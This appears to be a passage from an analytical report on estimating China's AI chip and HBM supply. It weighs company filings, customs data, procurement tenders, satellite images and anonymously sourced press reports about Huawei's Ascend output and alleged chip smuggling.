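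Makers of other chipmaking tools give forecasts as well as past sales. SemiAnalysis reports that most expected their Chinese business to shrink by about 25% in 2026. These companies lose sales when Washington tightens controls, so they have a stake in the policy, but they also take a legal risk if they mislead shareholders about a large market.

A supplier's revenue can be genuine while the final customer is hidden. The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026) reports that 5% of the American server maker Super Micro's revenue in 2024 and 2025 came from a front company, which allegedly worked with a Super Micro executive to smuggle AI chips to China. US prosecutors charged a Super Micro co-founder and two other people in March 2026 over servers worth at least $2.5 billion, according to Reuters' *US suspects Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand, Bloomberg News reports*. Bloomberg's sources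 named Alibaba as one of the final customers, which Alibaba denied. An auditor could have confirmed that Super Micro shipped the servers and received the money without learning where the servers ended up.

### Smuggled memory and unexplained revenue

The most speculative use of filings is to estimate smuggling from unexplained revenue. In *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) alleged that CoAsia Electronics, Samsung's HBM distributor in Greater China, was shipping HBM2E, an older type, to the Taiwanese chip-design firm Faraday. They said Faraday then had a packaging company attach the memory to a cheap processor with weak solder, so that Chinese buyers could melt the solder, remove the memory and throw the processor away. They pointed out that CoAsia's revenue rose sharply in 2025, just after the US controls on HBM took effect. The timing is suspicious but doesn't prove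 the allegation.

Patel and his co-authors considered the shipments technically legal because the rules judged a package by its processing speed. Their view is doubtful if the processor is a decoy. The exemption applies only "where the dominant function of the co-packaged integrated circuit is processing", according to TechRadar's *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors*.

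CoAsia and Faraday publish their revenue every month, and Epoch AI uses it to estimate how much memory reached Huawei:

*gigabytes reaching Huawei = (revenue − baseline revenue) ÷ $15 per gigabyte × 80%*

Suppose the two companies' revenue exceeded the baseline by $150 million, an invented figure. That would buy 10 million gigabytes, of which 8 million would reach Huawei. If each 910C needs 128 gigabytes and 80% of packages work, Huawei could make 50,000 working chips.

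The baseline is the weakest part of this analysis because it has to represent what the companies would have earned without any smuggling, and they had other reasons to grow. Faraday (2024) announced a project to package chips with HBM in October 2024, before the controls. When Faraday later forecast record revenue for 2025, it cited its growing experience with advanced manufacturing and packaging. This openly declared business makes Faraday a more plausible channel for HBM, but it is also an innocent explanation for higher sales.

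Rising memory prices also distort the baseline. According to SemiAnalysis, by April 2026 South Korea's memory exports were worth 3.6 times as much as a year earlier, while the weight of memory exported by South Korea, China and Taiwan was roughly flat. A distributor could therefore sell the same number of ordinary memory chips as before and still report a large "excess". Separately, if CoAsia did sell HBM to Faraday, which resold it, adding up both companies' extra revenue would count the same memory twice.

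The assumed price of $15 per gigabyte, or $360 for a 24-gigabyte stack, was reasonable at first but soon went out of date. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI chip smugglers exploit trade control loophole to bring banned HBM*, a Shenzhen broker said that a stack of HBM3E, a newer type, had sold for several hundred dollars a year earlier and now cost about $4,000. That is about $167 per gigabyte, which would cut the 50,000 chips in the example to 4,500. The correction should probably be smaller, because the street price includes smugglers' and brokers' profits, while the calculation needs the price that CoAsia or Faraday received.

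Epoch AI assumes that 80% of the memory goes to Huawei because Huawei makes about that share of China's AI computing power. Smuggled memory goes to whoever will pay for it, so the real share could be quite different. Later reporting offers some support for a high share. Huawei told some customers to find their own Samsung and SK hynix memory for its next chip, according to *The Information раскрыло схему контрабанды запрещённых HBM-микросхем в Китай* (2026), a Russian summary of an investigation by The Information.

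The type of memory matters too. Epoch AI assumes that the smuggled stacks are HBM3 or HBM3E, which would suit the Ascend 950DT, but the original allegation was about HBM2E, which would not. The formula also leaves out stacks broken during removal, which is apparently common. On the other hand, it covers only two companies, and brokers also sell memory taken from old Nvidia chips and cancelled projects.

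Epoch AI calls the estimate "highly speculative" and treats it as a scenario. It is easier to defend for 2025 than for 2026, when prices were much higher. The method is probably in use, since The Information describes a smuggler who runs his own chip-design firm, but that account is not evidence about CoAsia or Faraday.

### What customs records capture

Customs offices record the value of goods crossing a border, usually with their weight or quantity, the other country involved and a code for the type of product. Most countries use the same first six digits and can add more digits for finer categories. Code 8542.32 covers all memory chips, from the cheapest to HBM. Codes beginning with 8486 cover chipmaking machines.

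Dollar values can be very misleading when prices are changing. SemiAnalysis tracks CXMT through exports from the places where it has factories. In April 2026, those exports were up 776% from a year earlier by value but only 39% by number of units. Both figures leave out everything CXMT sells inside China, including any HBM for Huawei.

Machine imports are a better guide to future capacity, because a new machine typically arrives six to 18 months before it adds to production. SemiAnalysis found that China's imports of chipmaking equipment fell 13% in the first four months of 2026, and its imports of lithography machines fell 28%. These falls agree in direction with the toolmakers' own forecasts and suggest slower growth in capacity from late 2026. But imports may also have fallen because Chinese factories had stockpiled machines earlier or switched to domestic ones. The import records don't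 show whether a machine went to SMIC's most advanced lines, to a factory making older chips, or to a foreign-owned plant such as SK hynix's in Wuxi.

Analysts can test customs figures by comparing the exporting country's records with the importing country's. Suppose South Korea records memory exports of $100 million to mainland China and $50 million to Hong Kong, while China records imports of $145 million from South Korea. Exporters generally record the last destination they know of, and importers record where the goods were made, so most of the Hong Kong shipments probably continued to the mainland. Even when both countries report honestly, the figures rarely match exactly, because importers usually include freight and insurance in the value and exporters don't, and goods that leave in one month may arrive in the next.

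China's growing memory exports to Hong Kong are also weak evidence that restricted memory was entering the mainland. They rose 338% in the year to April 2026, and SemiAnalysis suggested that traders might be trying to get around restrictions. But China's memory exports to all destinations rose 236%, mostly because of higher prices. Relative to that total, exports to Hong Kong rose only about 30%, and those shipments were leaving the mainland.

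Stockpiling can make a short-lived rush of buying look like lasting growth in production. Epoch AI subtracts the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used from its estimate of world supply. In the last quarter of 2024, the unexplained remainder rose to about 38%, which fits reports that Chinese companies were buying ahead of the US controls. The remainder also includes other chip designers' use, unsold memory and errors in the model, so it doesn't measure China's stockpile.

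Smuggled HBM can be missing from both export and import records. The exporter can declare the shipment as a processor, which puts the memory under the wrong trade code, and couriers can carry the packages from Hong Kong to Shenzhen in their luggage, which leaves no import record. South Korean customs had found about $560 million of trade violations by May 2026, with roughly a third of that value in strategic goods such as chips. That third is less than 1% of the value of the memory China exported in April alone, which is too small to show up in a comparison of national totals.

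Records of individual shipments are more informative, but they too may not show where the hardware ends up. The data firm ImportGenius found that a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, once Nvidia's largest customer in South-East Asia, imported $4.6 billion of hardware in the year to December 2025, according to NDTV's *Alice Huang's Ties With Gaming Tycoons And Crime Syndicates*. Unnamed sources told the Financial Times that many of the processors went on to China, but Megaspeed has said its business is lawful. When Indonesian police raided another Megaspeed subsidiary in 2026, they found rows of server racks with the processors missing.

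## Procurement records and satellite images

Public buyers in China often publish the final user, model, quantity and price of the hardware they buy, details that customs records leave out. In October 2025, for example, ShanghaiTech University agreed to pay 39.3 million yuan (about $5.5 million) for 31 servers with eight Nvidia H20 chips each, plus networking and software. The contract was one of the last in a series of documents, and the earlier ones are much weaker evidence that the buyer received any chips.

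### From approval to acceptance

A large data centre usually needs official approval before construction. Approval shows that a developer has a plan and that officials accept it, but the developer may not yet have the chips or the money.

The buyer then publishes a tender. Beijing Big Data Center's *北京市政务云算扩容项目智能算力购置部分* (2026), a tender to expand the city government's AI computing, contains instructions for bidders, scoring rules, technical requirements and a draft contract. The technical requirements are usually the most useful. One specification on the Guangxi government procurement platform requires four Huawei Atlas 300I Duo cards in each server. These cards are for running models and are much weaker than the 910 series, so an analyst can't count every Huawei AI card in a tender as a 910B or 910C.

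Other buyers specify only an amount of computing power. Guangxi Information Center's *广西壮族自治区信息中心智能算力服务采购* (2026), a draft tender, requires at least 354 PFLOPS in 16-bit format, equal to about 358 H100s, for up to 41.94 million yuan. But the center wants a computing service, which the winner could provide from machines it already owns, so the tender may not lead to any new chip sales.

After receiving bids, the buyer names one or more candidates and later announces the award. In its *Notice of Candidate for Bid Winner Announcement* (2026), the listed company Pingzhi Information told shareholders that it was a candidate for a China Mobile computing project worth about 137 million yuan, but that the award and the amount were still uncertain. Even an award notice shows only who won the contract, and the supplier still has to obtain the chips.

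A signed contract is stronger evidence because both sides can enforce it in court. ShanghaiTech University's *跨学科多模态人工智能计算平台服务器集群（三期）合同书* (2025) gives the seller, a branch of China Telecom, 30 days to install the servers and pass the university's tests. The university pays 30% in advance and the rest after acceptance. Its staff must check the quantities, measure memory and network speeds, and run open-source AI models. A signed acceptance certificate would therefore be good evidence that the chips had arrived and worked. The contract lists the servers' origin as China because Inspur, a Chinese company, makes them. A search for imported equipment could therefore miss all 248 Nvidia chips.

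Buyers don't always publish the acceptance certificate, but a later maintenance contract can provide some of the same evidence. In the Longgang District government's *项目需求书* (statement of project requirements), a company in Shenzhen asked for quotes to maintain an AI cluster that it said was built and about to undergo acceptance. The cluster is in Guizhou province, hundreds of kilometres away, so sorting the records by the buyer's address would put it in the wrong place.

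### Tenders from the state telecoms companies

The most useful tenders for estimating demand for Huawei's Ascend chips come from China's three state-owned telecoms companies, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom. In 2025 China Mobile awarded contracts worth more than 5 billion yuan for AI servers to run models. Wallstreetcn's *The three major telecom operators have launched a battle for computing power* (2025) reports that about 3.4 billion yuan of this was for servers compatible with CANN, Huawei's software for programming Ascend chips. Huawei was not among the named winners, but Henan Kunlun, Huakun Zhenyu and Yangtze Computing were. MLex's *China's telecom giants step up AI-chip push as Beijing seeks tech independence* (2025) identifies these three as Huawei partners that build servers around its chips.

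The other 1.7 billion yuan was for servers compatible with CUDA, Nvidia's software platform. These servers don't necessarily contain Nvidia chips, because several Chinese designers also make chips that work with CUDA programs. One of them, Baidu's chip unit Kunlunxin, won orders worth more than 1 billion yuan from China Mobile's suppliers, according to The Standard's *Baidu chip design unit Kunlunxin wins over 1 billion yuan orders*. A large part of the money for CUDA-compatible servers therefore probably went to a Chinese chipmaker.

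Some of the largest tenders are for ordinary servers. The Next Web's *China Telecom's $1.7bn server deal hands Huawei a big win* (2026) describes an order for 40,000 servers, of which 28,000 were tied to Kunpeng, Huawei's line of general-purpose processors. The notices did not name the processors, and Huawei did not bid. *Chinese Chipmakers Win Big as China Unicom, ICBC Award USD1.5 Billion* (Peng, 2025) reports that China Unicom's 2025 tender for 87,000 servers was also for general-purpose machines and was shared among 11 manufacturers. The prices confirm that these were not AI servers. China Unicom's budget works out to about 91,000 yuan per server and China Telecom's to 289,000, while ShanghaiTech paid 1.25 million.

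The values in the notices can also mislead. In China Telecom's 2024–25 purchase, a subsidiary of Digital China bid 5.93 billion yuan for one package and 2.29 billion for another, according to the server brand Shenzhou Kuntai. But it won only 11% of the first package and 10% of the second. If each bid covered a whole package, as seems likely, the company could expect about 880 million yuan of business. Adding up the winners' bids would count the same servers many times over.

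China Mobile's tenders seem to have led to installed machines. The company bought 2,454 AI servers under its 2023–24 scheme, according to Yicai Global's *China Mobile opens world's biggest super computing hub run by global carrier*. In 2024 it sought nearly 8,000 more, according to Communications Today's *Chinese telecom giants invest billions in AI servers*. At eight chips per server, the two rounds together come to about 84,000 chips. At the end of 2024 China Mobile reported 29.2 EFLOPS of its own AI computing power in 16-bit format, which is equivalent to about 91,000 chips as fast as a 910B. The comparison is rough because the reported total includes older machines and possibly foreign chips, but it would be surprising if most of the servers had never arrived.

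The same kind of arithmetic can expose a mistake. TechNode's *China Mobile signs 155 million yuan deal for its compute platform* (2026) reports that China Mobile's Guangdong branch won the contract for a system of 910Cs with 160 EFLOPS in 16-bit format. If each chip provides 800 TFLOPS, the system would need 200,000 chips, at 775 yuan each. It would also have nearly five times as much computing power as China Mobile had built for itself by mid-2025. Perhaps someone wrote "exa" instead of "peta", which is a thousand times smaller. The system would then need 200 chips at 775,000 yuan each, which seems expensive even with storage and software included. The performance figure is unusable without the original notice.

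### Turning money into chips

The ShanghaiTech contract is easy to convert into H100-equivalents because it lists both the chip model and the quantity. It covers 31 servers with eight H20s each, or 248 chips. Nvidia rates the H20 at 296 TFLOPS in FP8, about 15% of the H100's speed, so the purchase equals about 37 H100s. This figure understates the chips' value for running AI models, because the H20 has more memory bandwidth than the H100.

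China Mobile's 3.4 billion yuan of Ascend servers is harder to convert into a chip count because the published results don't give the number of servers. An analyst has to assume a price per server, a number of chips per server and a chip model. ShanghaiTech's price of 1.25 million yuan is one possible guide to the server price. Another is China Mobile's 2024 purchase of about 8,000 servers, reportedly for around 15 billion yuan, or roughly 1.88 million each. The table assumes eight chips per server.

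| Assumed price per server | Servers | Chips | H100-equivalents if all are 910Bs | H100-equivalents if all are 910Cs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 million yuan | 2,720 | 21,800 | 7,000 | 17,600 |
| 1.88 million yuan | 1,810 | 14,500 | 4,700 | 11,700 |

The highest estimate is almost four times the lowest. It is probably too high, because a server with eight 910Cs should cost more than one with eight 910Bs. The servers are for running models, so some may contain chips weaker than either. But even 21,800 chips would be less than 3% of the 812,000 that IDC counted for Huawei in 2025, and the tender covers two years. Public tenders can confirm that there is a market for Ascend, but they cover too little of that market to be used to estimate Huawei's total output.

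### The planned data centres in Xinjiang

In July 2025 Bloomberg's *China wants to use 115,000 banned Nvidia chips* used approvals, tenders and company filings to show that Chinese companies planned to install more than 115,000 Nvidia chips in about three dozen data centres in the western deserts. Most of the chips would go to a single compound in Xinjiang. Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers* reported that local governments in Xinjiang and neighbouring Qinghai had approved 39 projects in the last quarter of 2024, and that the companies' plans named the H100 and H200. The two models have the same peak arithmetic speed, so the full plan would come to about 115,000 H100-equivalents, 50% more than the total for Huawei's cards in Guizhou.

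The documents didn't explain how the companies would get these restricted chips. Bloomberg confirmed that construction was under way in Yiwu county, but found no evidence that China had 115,000 banned chips or could obtain them. Asia Business Daily's article reported this correctly, but its headline said China had secured the chips.

Bloomberg also spoke to people familiar with US investigations, who hadn't known about the Xinjiang projects and knew of no smuggling network large enough to supply them. Two former senior Biden officials estimated that China had about 25,000 banned Nvidia chips in total. Nvidia said building data centres with smuggled chips made no sense. The officials and Nvidia both had reasons to prefer a small number. The officials had served in the administration that introduced the controls, and Nvidia was facing questions about where its products ended up.

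The 25,000 figure now looks too low. Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* cites both a Financial Times report that more than $1 billion of chips were smuggled between April and July and the alleged diversion of $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers. At an assumed $50,000 per chip, including its share of the server, the Super Micro case alone would involve 50,000 chips. This makes the Xinjiang plan more plausible than it seemed in 2025, but doesn't show that any of those chips went there. A developer also has reasons to name a well-known chip before finding a supplier, because the name may impress officials, lenders and future tenants.

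### Purchases by the military and universities

Many notices of military purchases are public, even though the purchases are politically sensitive. For *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) of CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, collected 2,857 AI-related award notices that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024. They found the notices with keyword searches and language models, and checked a sample by hand. The 2,090 notices that listed a value totaled $535.5 million. The average was about $256,000, enough for one or two of ShanghaiTech's servers.

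These awards cover everything from robots to language software, so they don't measure chip purchases. McFaul and colleagues also warn that the data exclude classified contracts and are not representative of all PLA purchases. The number of notices from May to December rose by 20% between the two years, from 1,039 to 1,249, not by 16% as they state.

Requests for bids contain more technical detail than award notices. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick describe hundreds of requests for American AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 H100s for research that included modelling infrared signatures. A request from July 2024 was for time on a supercomputer with Nvidia V100s or A100s. McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that requests can't show how widely the PLA uses American chips, but still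 conclude that restricting those chips would help the United States.

*PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the data company WireScreen, uses a larger collection of more than 3,800 military and government records from 2019 to 2025. Over 540 of them name a chip model, with the A100 appearing in 177 and the H100 in 58. These are counts of documents, so they don't show how many chips the buyers wanted or received. Some tenders failed because suppliers couldn't find the hardware. WireScreen also found military units trying to put Nvidia chips in servers from approved Chinese brands so that the purchases would look domestic. Like other research firms, WireScreen benefits from publishing striking findings.

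Nvidia replied that advanced AI systems usually need at least 100,000 chips, far more than the documents showed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls*. That is a fair point about China's total computing power but less persuasive about military use, since 16 H100s may be plenty for a laboratory that models infrared signatures.

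The PLA's requests for Nvidia chips are also indirect evidence about Huawei's Ascend chips. Many PLA documents require domestic technology, and at least one defence contractor advertises its use of Ascends, according to the Taipei Times (2025). A unit that asks for Nvidia anyway presumably has a practical reason, such as needing to keep existing software working or being unable to get enough Ascends.

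Universities and research institutes leave similar records. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that these institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) distinguishes tenders from awarded contracts. One awarded contract was for four A100s for a research academy under China's industry ministry. C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents and says its total almost certainly understates the trade. The ShanghaiTech contract, signed in the same period, covers more than four times as many chips as C4ADS's total, though C4ADS may have left out H20s because Washington had begun to license them.

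### Missing and repeated purchases

Private companies buy many chips but don't have to publish tenders. ByteDance reportedly took about 80% of Cambricon's main chip in 2024, but government procurement sites might not list any of those purchases. Counts based on public tenders therefore give too much weight to state buyers, who have political reasons to choose Chinese chips. China Mobile's Guangdong contract excluded imported equipment, so Huawei only had to beat other Chinese suppliers. A Longgang District government *项目需求书* (project requirements document) justifies new AI servers by citing Shenzhen's AI plan and the needs of "potential" customers. Such a purchase is evidence of official policy, but the servers could sit idle if the customers don't come.

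Gaps in the records can look like changes in buying. McFaul and colleagues lacked a set of contracts from January to April 2023, so they could not compare the two full years. If officials start removing sensitive notices, or buyers stop naming chip models, a count of Nvidia purchases will fall even if the buying continues.

Double counting, by contrast, inflates totals. The same chips can appear in an approval, a tender, an award and a contract, and again when the chip designer announces the order. Telecoms companies also both buy and sell servers. China Telecom sold ShanghaiTech its H20 servers, so an analyst who added the carriers' purchases to the universities' might count them twice. Removing duplicates by project name can wrongly exclude separate purchases. ShanghaiTech University's *跨学科多模态人工智能计算平台服务器集群(四期)* (2026) has the same buyer, seller and project name as the 2025 contract except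 for the phase number, but it is a separate purchase.

### What satellites can see

Satellite images can show whether a planned building exists, which procurement documents often can't. The Financial Times obtained Planet Labs satellite images of three chip plants in Guanlan, a district of Shenzhen. Images from 2022 and April 2025 show a huge complex going up, according to heise online's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer*. OODA Loop's *Satellite images reveal Huawei's advanced chip production line in China* notes that the plants share a distinctive style.

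The images could not show who ran the plants, so the Financial Times relied on visits to the area and people familiar with the matter. Those people said that Huawei ran one plant and was the main force behind all three. The toolmaker SiCarrier and the memory company SwaySure reportedly ran the other two. DigiTimes, a Taiwanese trade publication, cited sources who said that the supposed Huawei plant was probably SwaySure's. The disagreement affects forecasts of Ascend output, because a Huawei plant might make compute dies and a SwaySure plant would presumably make memory.

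Ownership records don't settle who runs a plant either. *China's chip cities*, by Sinocities, points out that China's corporate registry lists a Shenzhen city investment company as the sole owner of SiCarrier, while the US Commerce Department lists "Huawei Starlight Engineering Department" as one of SiCarrier's aliases. Even if analysts knew who ran each plant, satellite images wouldn't show them which machines were inside or what share of the dies worked.

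Satellite images show more about data centres because much of their power and cooling equipment stands outdoors. If each chip in the Xinjiang plan needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling, the 115,000 chips would need about 170 megawatts. If images showed equipment for only 20 megawatts, the site could run no more than about 13,000 chips. Equipment for the full 170 megawatts would show that the developer had spent heavily, but the halls could still be empty or full of Huawei's chips. Heat from the cooling units would be better evidence that machines were running, though it wouldn't identify the chips or show whether they were doing useful work.

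## Press reports from unnamed sources

Some of Huawei's staff, suppliers and customers know how many chips it plans to make next year and how many it has to throw away. Contracts and satellite images can't show these numbers, but a few of these people talk to reporters on condition of anonymity.

Accounts from unnamed sources are the main public evidence of internal targets, yields and orders, and often the only evidence of failures. Epoch AI recounts that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, couldn't complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. Neither company had much reason to announce the failure. Press reports can also show how much of an order was delivered. Wccftech's *ByteDance Reportedly Acquires 100,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B AI Chips* cites a Reuters report that ByteDance had ordered more than 100,000 910Bs but received only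 30% of them. The headline therefore includes about 70,000 chips that Huawei hadn't delivered.

### Judging a source without a name

"People familiar with the matter" could be factory managers or a customer's purchasing staff. A buyer who has tested a chip knows how fast it runs and what it costs, but probably knows Huawei's total output only from Huawei. In 2025, for example, Huawei told customers it was ready to sell 200,000 910Cs by the end of the year, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. A customer who honestly repeated that number to a reporter would be passing on Huawei's sales pitch.

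Articles rarely explain what an unnamed source hopes to gain by talking. "Not authorized to speak" explains only why the source wants anonymity. A Huawei manager might leak a high target to win orders, while a customer might praise Huawei's chips to get a better price from Nvidia.

The number of sources matters less than how they learned what they know, since two people who saw the same slide are nearly one source. Articles are more helpful when they give the number of sources for each claim. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), an investigation of a secret Chinese chipmaking machine, cites two people on the machine's condition and four on Huawei's wider role in the supply chain. It also cites patent filings and auction listings, which other people can look up.

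Claims with a date are the easiest to check later. In April 2025, the Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources said Huawei would receive the first samples of its planned 910D as early as late May and hoped the chip would beat the H100, according to Fortune (2025). That September, Bloomberg's sources said the 910C's successor, which the industry had been calling the 910D, was due in late 2026. Huawei calls its late-2026 chip the 950DT, and it has about half the H100's speed in FP8. The chip the Journal described did not reach the market in 2025, though the samples may well have existed.

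### Bloomberg's production report

Bloomberg's article from the end of September 2025 is probably the most widely repeated report on Huawei's output. Its sources said Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910C chips in 2026, roughly double the 2025 number. Output across the Ascend line would rise from up to 1 million dies to as many as 1.6 million. Huawei did not respond to Bloomberg's questions.

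The die total covered two products. One was the 910C, with two dies, and the other was the chip due in late 2026, with four dies and a target of 100,000 units:

*(600,000 × 2) + (100,000 × 4) = 1,600,000 dies*

The plan was therefore for 700,000 finished chips, which may not have been an increase. The 300,000 910Cs expected in 2025 would use 600,000 dies. If the remaining 400,000 dies went into single-die 910Bs, Huawei would finish 700,000 chips in 2025 as well. The total computing power of its chips would still grow, because the 910C is much faster than the 910B.

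Bloomberg noted that these projections included dies Huawei already had in stock and relied on Huawei's internal estimates of how many would fail. If 500,000 of the 1.6 million dies came from stock (an invented figure), Chinese factories would have to make only 1.1 million. The failure estimates could also be wrong. If Huawei's planners assumed that 80% of packages would work and only 60% did, the 600,000 910Cs would become 450,000.

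Bloomberg's sources don't seem to be promoting Huawei. They called its yields underwhelming, said it had struggled to ship the 910C for much of 2025, and dismissed as unrealistic other reports that Chinese companies would try to triple their chip production. This makes it more likely that they were describing a real plan, though Huawei could still fall short of it or change it. Bloomberg's own research analysts called the article an "unconfirmed report" in a comment printed with it.

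A year later, Huawei reported at least 1,000 supernodes, which went to over 370 customers according to The Indian Express' *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*. This is only a partial check on Bloomberg's figures because Huawei didn't break down the shipments, so the total is consistent with those figures or much lower ones.

Other publications repeated the story with varying care. MEXC News' *Huawei's aggressive AI chip target threatens Nvidia's market dominance* kept both qualifications. KrASIA's *Huawei plans to double chip output in 2026* dropped them but still counted output in dies and mentioned the unnamed sources. RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips* summarized the plan as "Doubled chip output", which sounds as if it had already happened. Asia Times wrote that Huawei was "announcing plans", although Huawei had announced no such plans, and only afterwards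 credited Bloomberg's sources.

CEO Insights Asia (2025) made the most serious mistake, reporting that Huawei aimed to make up to 1.6 million chips, more than twice the number in the plan. In *invezz news on Huawei*, SemiWiki forum user DanX posted a summary from the website Invezz that contained the same error. DanX didn't know where Invezz had got its information but found it "quite close to other reports and industry rumors". Those other reports may also have been retellings of Bloomberg's.

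### Where two later figures came from

Many accounts of Huawei's 2026 output include 750,000 Ascend 950PR chips. The number seems to have first appeared in Reuters' *Huawei's new AI chip finds favour with ByteDance, Alibaba* on 27 March 2026. Two people told Reuters that Huawei planned to ship about that many during the year. Mass production would begin in April, and full-scale shipments only in the second half.

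Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* later reported that Huawei "is said to be targeting production of" roughly 750,000 chips, without mentioning Reuters. Epoch AI then used the Tom's Hardware figure. A reader of Epoch AI's study would have to trace the figure through Tom's Hardware to Reuters to learn that it came from two unnamed people describing a plan. The figure had also changed from shipments to production, and the two can differ considerably in a year when most deliveries come late.

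The same two people and a third also said that the 950PR uses ordinary DDR memory and that a more expensive version has HBM. Their account supports Epoch AI's view over the product listings that mention HBM, but laboratories haven't determined which memory the chip uses. Anyone who opens a 950PR can check, and the result would also show how much these sources knew.

The figures for Huawei's AI chip revenue, $7.5 billion in 2025 and an expected $12 billion in 2026, come from a Financial Times report of 1 May 2026. Reuters' *Huawei expects AI chip revenue to jump at least 60% this year* (2026) credits the newspaper and says the $12 billion was based on orders already received. The Financial Times attributed the information about those orders to two people with knowledge of the matter, according to National Technology News' *Huawei set to capture 'largest share' of China's AI chip market*. A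 fuller copy of the Reuters story, by Arámburo, ends with a warning that Reuters could not immediately verify the report. Tom's Hardware gave both figures without the warning or the newspaper's name.

The 2025 figure should be more reliable than the 2026 one, because 2025 was over and Huawei's accountants would have known the actual figure. The 2026 figure depended on Huawei delivering what customers had ordered, and those orders were still changing. Two days earlier, three people had told Reuters that Chinese internet companies were rushing to secure Ascend 950s after DeepSeek released its V4 model.

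The two 2026 figures are at least compatible. Reuters' sources put the 950PR's price at about 50,000 yuan a card, and Tom's Hardware reported a later rise of about 20%, to roughly 60,000 yuan. At that price, 750,000 cards would bring in 45 billion yuan, or about $6.2 billion. That is just over half of $12 billion, and the Financial Times reported that most of the orders were for the 950PR. But this calculation assumes one chip per card, and the two news organizations behind the 2026 figures may have talked to some of the same people.

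Reported orders are harder to reconcile with the supply. In December, TechNode (2025) relayed a Chinese report that ByteDance alone planned to buy more than 40 billion yuan of Ascend chips in 2026. If ByteDance spent 40 billion yuan on 950PRs at 60,000 yuan each, it would take about 670,000 of the 750,000, leaving about 80,000 for Alibaba, Tencent and everyone else. Some of the reported orders were probably never going to be delivered that year.

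### Circular reporting

Circular reporting happens when several publications repeat one claim and the repetition looks like independent confirmation. Writers can cause this without lying, just by leaving out where the claim came from.

Epoch AI's methodology lists the outside estimates behind its Huawei totals for 2024 and 2025. For the 910C in 2025, SemiAnalysis estimated 653,000 chips, the investment research firm Bernstein 350,000 and Bloomberg about 300,000. Epoch AI chose roughly 600,000 because SemiAnalysis gave far more detail and knows the industry well. The choice is sensible, but it means that Epoch AI's total of 800,000 Ascends for 2025 and SemiAnalysis' 805,000 are not independent estimates.

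The estimates it set aside agree fairly closely. Bernstein's estimate of 350,000 910Cs and 350,000 910Bs would require 1.05 million dies, close to Bloomberg's ceiling of 1 million for the year. SemiAnalysis' mix would require about 1.46 million. Bernstein and Bloomberg may have had better information about Huawei's dies, or they may have relied on the same source.

Epoch AI notes that its 2026 estimate of 1.5 million Ascends closely matches a Wall Street Journal report of what Huawei expected to ship. The match is only weak support for the estimate, because the two figures may share a source. Half of Epoch AI's total is the 750,000 950PRs from the Reuters report, and the Journal's sources may have seen the same Huawei plan. If they did, and Huawei then shipped only 500,000 950PRs, both totals would be 250,000 too high.

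Agreement on the other 750,000 chips is better evidence, because Epoch AI estimated them from supplies of memory. But the memory estimates are very uncertain, especially for smuggling, and a researcher whose model comes close to a published number has less reason to keep looking for mistakes. The Journal's figure modestly supports the idea that Huawei had a plan of about this size, but it can't show whether Huawei carried out the plan.

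An invented example shows what happens when an analyst misses this kind of overlap. Suppose two independent sources estimate a company's output at 600,000 and 900,000 chips, each with a 95% margin of error of 400,000. Their average is 750,000, with a margin of about 283,000. Now suppose two more publications repeat the 900,000, and the analyst counts all four reports as independent. The average rises to 825,000 and the margin shrinks to 200,000, so the analyst thinks output is almost certainly above 625,000, even though one of the two original sources estimated 600,000.

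Reports can also overlap partially, as when different people have seen versions of the same plan. If *n* equally reliable reports have errors with a correlation of *r* (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are identical), together they are worth

*n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)*

independent reports. Four reports with a correlation of 0.5 are worth only 1.6, and at that correlation even a hundred would be worth slightly less than two.

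### A prototype that makes light

In December 2025 Reuters reported that China had built a prototype EUV lithography machine in a secret laboratory in Shenzhen. Former engineers from ASML, the Dutch company that makes all the world's commercial EUV machines, had helped copy its technology. The prototype had been complete since early 2025 and could generate EUV light, but it had not produced a working chip. The government wanted working chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

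An EUV machine fires a laser at drops of molten tin to make a hot plasma that gives off EUV light, and mirrors direct the light onto a wafer. A working chip needs many layers of tiny patterns printed in exactly the right places, so the mirrors must be very accurate. Reuters' sources said the optics still needed a lot of work. Volume production also requires a powerful light source that runs reliably for long periods. ASML had a working prototype in 2001, but the first commercial chips made with its EUV machines came only in 2019.

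Some retellings lost these distinctions. Reuters's own opening was ambiguous, describing a prototype of a machine "capable of producing" cutting-edge chips, and Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025) used nearly the same words. StratNews Global went further, writing that the device "can produce advanced semiconductors", but reported two paragraphs later that it had not yet made a working chip. In June 2026 NDTV Profit wrote in *How The Extra Ultravoilet Lithographic Machine Became China's Project Manhattan?* that the prototype hadn't made "commercially viable" advanced chips, which wrongly suggests that it had made some other kind.

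The evidence from 2026 supports the claim that China has an EUV effort, but not that the effort has produced a working chip. In August, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) still described "an EUV prototype with no chips". In October, Huawei's Richard Yu confirmed that China was developing EUV equipment but gave no date, according to *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026).

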